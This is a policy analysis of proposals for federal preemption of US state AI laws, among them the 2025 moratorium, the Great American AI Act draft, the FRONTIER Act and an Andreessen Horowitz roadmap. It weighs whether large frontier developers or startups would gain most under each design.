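Lobbying is a poor measure of who benefits from preemption. Suppose a state law costs one large company $10 million a year and costs each of 1,000 startups $50,000, or $50 million in total. No startup would spend $1 million on lobbyists to save $50,000, but the large company might well spend it to save $10 million. Judging the law by who lobbied against it would then lead to the wrong conclusion that it mainly hurt the large company.

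The kind of law a company wants preempted is better evidence of whom preemption helps. OpenAI, Google and TechNet focused on laws about frontier models, which almost no startup has to obey. Under OpenAI's 2026 plan, a startup with a companion chatbot would still face different child-safety rules in different states. OpenAI would face them too, but it has far more staff to handle them and would also get a single national standard for its frontier models.

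That standard would not free OpenAI from its present duties, since OpenAI wants Congress to enact similar ones, but it would protect the company from any stricter frontier law that a state might pass later. The Center for American Progress argued in 2025 that the largest firms want a more permissive legal environment as well as clarity. This describes OpenAI's 2025 filing better than its 2026 plan. But OpenAI was still seeking limits on its liability in April 2026, when it supported an Illinois bill to protect developers from some lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that the bill covered events such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It protected only developers that published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly.

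Trade groups' economic estimates do not show who gains either. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) calculates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through taxes on growth from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Even if the figure is right, it is an estimate of government revenue and does not show how large and small companies would share the underlying growth.

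### Preemption without a replacement

Critics have a stronger argument when they say that Congress has not written national rules to replace the state laws it would preempt. When Congress wanted uniform food labels in 1990, it wrote national labeling standards. The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws came with no national standards. Jay Obernolte, who promoted it in the House, had said that February, "We can't preempt something with nothing." Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, told Obsolete that companies often tell states to leave an issue to Congress and then make it impossible for Congress to act. His example was privacy, where Congress had still passed no national law six years after California passed its own.

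Supporters of preemption reply that states could still enforce laws that aren't specific to AI. The House text left generally applicable laws in place, so a state could have used an ordinary fraud statute against a company that used AI to cheat its customers. Supporters also doubt that states can regulate AI well. In *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), lawyer Oliver Roberts considers states ill-equipped to regulate a complex technology that affects national security. He suggests that Congress could preempt only state rules on frontier models and let states regulate the use of AI in areas such as job interviews.

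That narrower version would be easier to defend on security grounds but harder to present as help for startups, since the frontier laws cover few of them. Haykel, who opposed the moratorium, accepts that preemption could in principle spare startups high compliance costs. Haykel objected to losing public protections with no federal ones to replace them.

The White House's March 2026 framework proposed to keep general state laws that protect children and consumers, but this did not satisfy most critics. The Consumer Federation of America said the framework protected "Big Tech bottom lines over everyday people". NetChoice, whose members include Google and Amazon, applauded it, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. Companies of every size could welcome lighter rules, so these reactions don't establish that the largest would benefit most.

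### Why opponents broke with the industry

Marsha Blackburn reversed her position in 2025 because of a drafting problem. Her compromise with Ted Cruz exempted state laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and images, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Companies could have used that phrase to challenge the laws she wanted to save. Just before the vote, Obsolete concluded, drawing on an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, that the exemption did not seem to work. Blackburn did not oppose federal AI law in general. MultiState reports that in 2026 she released the first legislative text for a federal framework, covering consumer safety, children, platform liability and intellectual property.

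Other Republicans had different reasons. Rand Paul and Josh Hawley reportedly signed Blackburn's letter asking the Senate majority leader to remove the moratorium. A consultant to its opponents told Obsolete that some Republicans, like Hawley, disliked special treatment for Big Tech, and that others cared about states' rights. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene accused the moratorium's sponsors of "destroying federalism", an objection that would apply equally to a moratorium that helped only startups.

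The split has continued in the states. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted rules on chatbots, but the state House refused to advance them because its speaker thought AI regulation should be left to the federal government. In Utah, a frontier AI bill stalled after the White House told lawmakers it was "categorically opposed". *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) describes both cases and adds that Illinois passed its frontier bill almost unanimously, with Republican support.

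Forty state attorneys general signed a joint letter in 2025 objecting to the moratorium because they would have lost laws they enforce, including those against sexually explicit deepfakes, automated phone scams and algorithms that landlords use to set rents. More than 140 civil society groups also opposed it. Branch argued on civil rights grounds that states could no longer require audits of hiring tools for bias against women, people of color and disabled applicants. Workers have a similar interest in California's proposed "No Robo Bosses Act", which would stop employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline someone.

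These arguments are about who gets hurt, and most of them do not depend on the size of the company responsible. A biased hiring tool does the same damage whether a large company or a startup sells it. Critics who call preemption a gift to Big Tech are often arguing for consumer protection, and that argument could succeed even if startups gained the most from preemption.

AI safety groups focus more directly on the largest companies because those companies build the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute lobbied against the 2025 moratorium, but some safety advocates would accept preemption in exchange for strong federal rules. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that OpenAI's June plan could be an acceptable deal "if details are good".

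### Anthropic and the charge of regulatory capture

The opposing argument is that regulation itself protects the largest companies. Compliance costs burden small companies more, so a large company may welcome rules that would put a new competitor out of business. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged this difference in a letter to California's governor, urging the state to exempt small developers from requirements that "larger companies are in a better position to bear". If state laws entrench incumbents in this way, preempting those laws helps challengers.

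Anthropic became the main target of this charge. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke with much of the industry in June 2025 by calling the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times. He warned that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 that September. In October, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups.

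Amodei replied a week later that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, although small frontier developers must still publish transparency reports.

The text of SB 53 gives Sacks little support, because its strictest duties bind Anthropic itself and a handful of other companies, most of them larger. Anthropic already had a safety framework, which could have made compliance easier for it than for its rivals, but the advantage cannot be large, since Google says that most frontier labs already have such frameworks. Sacks could still argue that mild laws make harsher ones easier to pass, and that the harsher ones might reach startups, but SB 53 offers no direct evidence for that prediction.

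### Who pays for the campaign

Both startup investors and people at the largest AI companies are funding the push against state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that seeks preemption. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who gave personally with his wife, Anna.

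Meta decided in 2025 to put tens of millions of dollars into fighting state AI bills, according to PYMNTS's *Meta to Invest ‘Tens of Millions’ to Combat State-Level AI Bills*. The article also reports that Meta had spent $518,000 that spring lobbying against technology bills in California. American Edge, a lobbying group that has received tens of millions from Meta, bought at least $1 million of advertising for the moratorium. The group's recent advertisements had featured American manufacturers rather than Meta.

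Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Its donation is no better evidence of who benefits from state laws than Meta's spending is. Supporters of preemption have spent more but have not secured a federal law. Broadband Breakfast describes the industry's push as entering the next Congress "after a run of setbacks".

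Andreessen Horowitz's investments complicate its claim to speak for startups. The firm has stakes in OpenAI and in xAI, which sued to block Colorado's AI law, and it has backed newer labs such as Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen sits on Meta's board. The firm can therefore profit from preemption that helps large AI companies, even if preemption does little for the small ones in its portfolio.

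Andreessen Horowitz also owns shares in many small companies and loses money when regulation puts them out of business, so its interest in startups is real, and its investments don't make its argument about compliance costs wrong. The law it requested is better evidence of who would benefit. In its March 2025 filing, the firm called for a federal law that "preempts state-specific restrictions on model development". Such a law would help OpenAI and xAI, along with any startup that trains its own models. A startup that only uses someone else's model to screen job applicants would still have to follow state hiring laws.

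## How the answer changes with what Congress puts in place of state laws

Since the moratorium failed in 2025, the main federal proposals would generally have Congress regulate how companies develop models and let states keep regulating how people use them. In its March 2026 framework, the White House called development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. But preempting state laws on development does little for startups that build on another company's model.

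### A moratorium with no federal standard

The House's 2025 moratorium would have helped companies of almost every kind, including startups that only sell applications. It is the only one of the five designs compared here that would have blocked state laws on AI in hiring. It would also have freed the largest technology companies from state laws on frontier models, without imposing federal duties on any company in return.

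In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study of earlier technologies, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that Congress typically replaces the state laws it preempts with federal rules. For example, it set strict food-labeling rules that states could enforce but not change. In 1967 it overrode state rules on car emissions but let California seek a waiver, so carmakers faced at most two standards.

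Congress can replace state laws with a far weaker federal standard, as it did after Vermont required labels on genetically modified food. The closest precedent for a moratorium that bars state laws without replacing them is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which cut back federal regulation and also barred states from regulating rates, routes and services. Airlines still had to follow federal safety rules.

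A bare moratorium might also be unconstitutional. As Fu and Phillips-Robins explain, the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates private conduct there.

### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that would preempt, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States would keep their laws on use and deployment, their general laws, and common-law claims such as product liability.

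Trahan's office said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, meaning that federal law would impose similar duties, which state attorneys general could enforce. The office said the draft would preempt California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of SB 942, on labeling AI content. Roll Call noted that the draft does not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt all three frontier laws.

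The draft would have helped small developers by ending their duty to publish training data summaries under AB 2013. That duty is fairly light, so the savings would have been modest.

The *Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would have imposed heavier rules on the largest developers than state law does. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety framework and hire an independent verification organization, a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department, to audit it twice a year. Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits. The federal audit requirement would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

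NetChoice generally supported the effort but told Roll Call that the "aggressive auditing regime" could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk. Few entrepreneurs would face those audits, which apply to companies with $500 million in revenue.

### The FRONTIER Act as a ceiling

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on July 23. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

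| Tier | Coverage threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register and pay fees; report regularly on risks from internal use |
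| Very large frontier developer | Also has gross revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. The verification organization judges whether the framework is good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

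A company must pass both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier, so a new laboratory that has spent $1 billion but earned less than $50 million stays in the lowest one. But it could move up while still much smaller than the largest companies. If it earned $20 million and spent $400 million in each of three years, its totals of $60 million and $1.2 billion would make it a large frontier developer, which must publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit. Its revenue would still be far below SB 53's $500 million threshold, so the federal ceiling would require more of this challenger than California's law does. The company could still afford to comply, since even a $2 million audit would equal only 0.5 percent of its yearly spending.

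Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. Trahan's office says in its *Section-by-Section Summary* that the target is "closely related" state laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The word "new" could lead to litigation, because a state might argue that the word exempts duties already in force.

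**What Section 9 saves.** States could still pass and enforce:

- general laws that do not target AI developers;
- laws on the use or deployment of AI, including consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws, as long as they put no duties on developers about building or releasing models;
- laws protecting minors from harm caused by AI;
- rules on state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

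A 20-person firm that sells a hiring tool built on another company's model would see no change, because state hiring laws would still apply to the firm or its customers. A startup that trains a small model would probably still have to obey AB 2013, since the summary of training data it requires need not concern catastrophic risk. The sponsors met many critics' objections by narrowing the June draft's preemption, but they also dropped its clearest benefit for startups.

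Small developers would gain some protection from future state laws. The ban on state rules covers developers of any AI model, while the federal duties apply only to models at or above 10^26 operations. For example, a state could not require catastrophic-risk audits of a small model built for biology, even though the model would face no federal audit.

The relief from existing laws would therefore go mainly to frontier developers, who would take on federal duties in exchange. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals, and a violation could cost $10 million a day. But no federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way, which would give frontier developers some protection against improvised federal action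 as well as state law.

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said that the bill covers a "handful of companies" and not startups. He presented this as a reason for startups to welcome the bill, but its narrow scope also means that it could not remove many of their current compliance costs.

### The November revision as a floor

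Trahan's November 19 outline would let states keep frontier laws that are more protective than the federal one. If the July tiers stayed the same, the largest companies would have to meet the federal duties and any stricter state duties. A new laboratory would also have to meet any stricter state duties, but it would have fewer federal ones. Nothing would change for the hiring firm, again.

A federal floor would therefore save companies very little compliance work. It displaces only weaker state laws, and a company that meets the stricter federal standard has often already done most of what those laws require. A floor could eliminate some duplicate paperwork, but companies would still have to watch for new laws in fifty states. Companies that want preemption for uniformity would get almost no uniformity, and the largest would face more regulation than they do now.

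No version is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the July bill after its referral to two House committees. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

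### Andreessen Horowitz's proposal

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) proposes the same division in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. Congress would lead on model development, and states would police harmful uses, including in children's safety and mental health. People could still bring injury claims in state courts.

The firm's proposed federal rules on models would be light. Developers of base models would disclose who built the model, its release date, the period its training data covers, its intended uses and formats, its languages, and its terms of service. The FRONTIER Act's transparency report covers similar basics but adds the results of catastrophic-risk assessments. The firm would exempt less powerful models and does not propose mandatory safety frameworks or audits, though it suggests a federal office could test for national security risks.

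A small developer would gain if the law displaced AB 2013, but a frontier developer would gain more, because it would only have to disclose a short list of facts instead of maintaining safety frameworks and undergoing audits. The hiring firm would keep its state duties. a16z also wants AI providers to offer parental controls and have protocols for users who talk about suicide. Since states could still regulate children's safety, a chatbot startup might have to follow both federal rules and state rules that vary.

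The proposals most clearly aimed at startups don't involve preemption. The firm suggests a National AI Competitiveness Institute that would give entrepreneurs and researchers access to computing power, datasets and testing tools. That access could lower a new company's costs even if every state law stayed in force.

### Four companies under five designs

The table shows changes from current state law, assuming that the hiring firm does not train or modify the model it uses, that the small-model startup offers a generative system to the public in California, and that the November revision keeps the July tiers.

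| Design | 20-person hiring-tool firm | Startup training a small model | New laboratory: above 10^26 operations, $1 billion spent, under $50 million in revenue | Giant above the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium with no standard | Escapes state AI hiring laws | Escapes AB 2013 | Escapes state frontier laws | Escapes most state AI laws |
| Great American AI Act draft | No change | Escapes AB 2013 for three years | Files federal model reports instead of state ones | Trades state frontier duties for federal ones, with audits twice a year |
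| FRONTIER Act as a ceiling | No change | No change now; some protection from future state laws | Files federal model and incident reports instead of state ones | Trades state frontier duties for those of all three federal tiers |
| November revision as a floor | No change | No change | Files federal reports and obeys stricter state laws | Takes on all three federal tiers and obeys stricter state laws |
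| Andreessen Horowitz's proposal | No change | Probably escapes AB 2013 and the federal disclosure rule | Discloses basic facts instead of meeting state frontier duties | Discloses basic facts instead of meeting state frontier duties |

The hiring firm gains only from the moratorium, which the Senate rejected. The giant gains most clearly from the moratorium and from Andreessen Horowitz's plan. It gains from the two ceilings only if it values a single national standard more than it dislikes stricter audits.

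### Preemption with heavier or lighter rules

Some federal proposals, such as Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft, would regulate far more than frontier models. Depending on its exemptions, a law that broad could impose new duties on a startup with a chatbot or an image generator, even in states that now impose none.

National rules can also become a burden over time. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, which critics blame for slowing innovation more than safety requires. A single regulator spares companies from conflicting rules, but if it is slow, they can't turn to a state with a faster one.

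Anthropic's own bill drew the opposite complaint from safety advocates, who considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Politico published the confidential draft in October 2026 after the company had circulated it in Congress. The draft would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license the verification organizations and could suspend a model before any court ruled.

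Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic had opposed the 2025 moratorium partly because it came without a federal plan, so supporting preemption with federal rules was consistent with that position. The dispute was over how strong those rules should be and how many state laws they should displace.

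### Why some critics changed their minds

The June draft left states free to regulate the use of AI, which is how most of them address discrimination, fraud, deepfakes and AI companions. In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, Public Citizen's J.B. Branch criticized the draft for doing nothing about those harms and called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating." Branch's doubt that Congress would ever supply the missing protections is more convincing, given its failure to pass laws on children's online safety and privacy.

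Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft because its preemption could have stopped states from passing even light transparency rules. It endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors limited preemption to the catastrophic risks the bill addresses, according to *ICYMI*, a release from Trahan's office. The Institute for Law & AI also opposed passing the June draft as written and asked for narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. In July its researcher Charlie Bullock called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Trahan's office.

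Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) softened its opposition only partly. Its president, Brad Carson, had told Roll Call in June that preemption would be a "generational mistake". In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed the revisions but objected that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for outside verification would take years to develop. The preemption also had no expiration date, and whistleblowers had no channel for reporting violations.

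The bill's text supports the complaint about timing. Section 9 has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. Verification would begin up to a year after Commerce licensed the first organization able to do it. Large developers could spend a year or more free of some state duties before the federal replacements took effect. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, wants state laws to remain until the federal rules are ready. That change would remove the temporary benefit to large developers without taking anything from startups.

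ARI also warned that courts might apply the preemption to safety laws for patients and consumers. The incident-reporting clause could be read that way because it covers any "material failure of a safety mitigation," even one that poses no catastrophic risk. A state might therefore be unable to require chatbot developers to report safety failures that harm adults.

Congressional Democrats were divided from the start. A House Democratic commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, rejected the June draft because it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Lieu agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent but said a bill needed consensus among lawmakers and outside groups. The American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, opposed the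 preemption. Republicans were divided too. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise supported preemption but looked to the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, not Obernolte, to write the bill.

By October, one House Democrat had proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee had released a framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Trahan switched to a floor about two weeks after her party won both chambers. The change brought her closer to the Democrats and advocacy groups that had opposed preemption, but it gave up the uniform standard that companies of every size had asked for.
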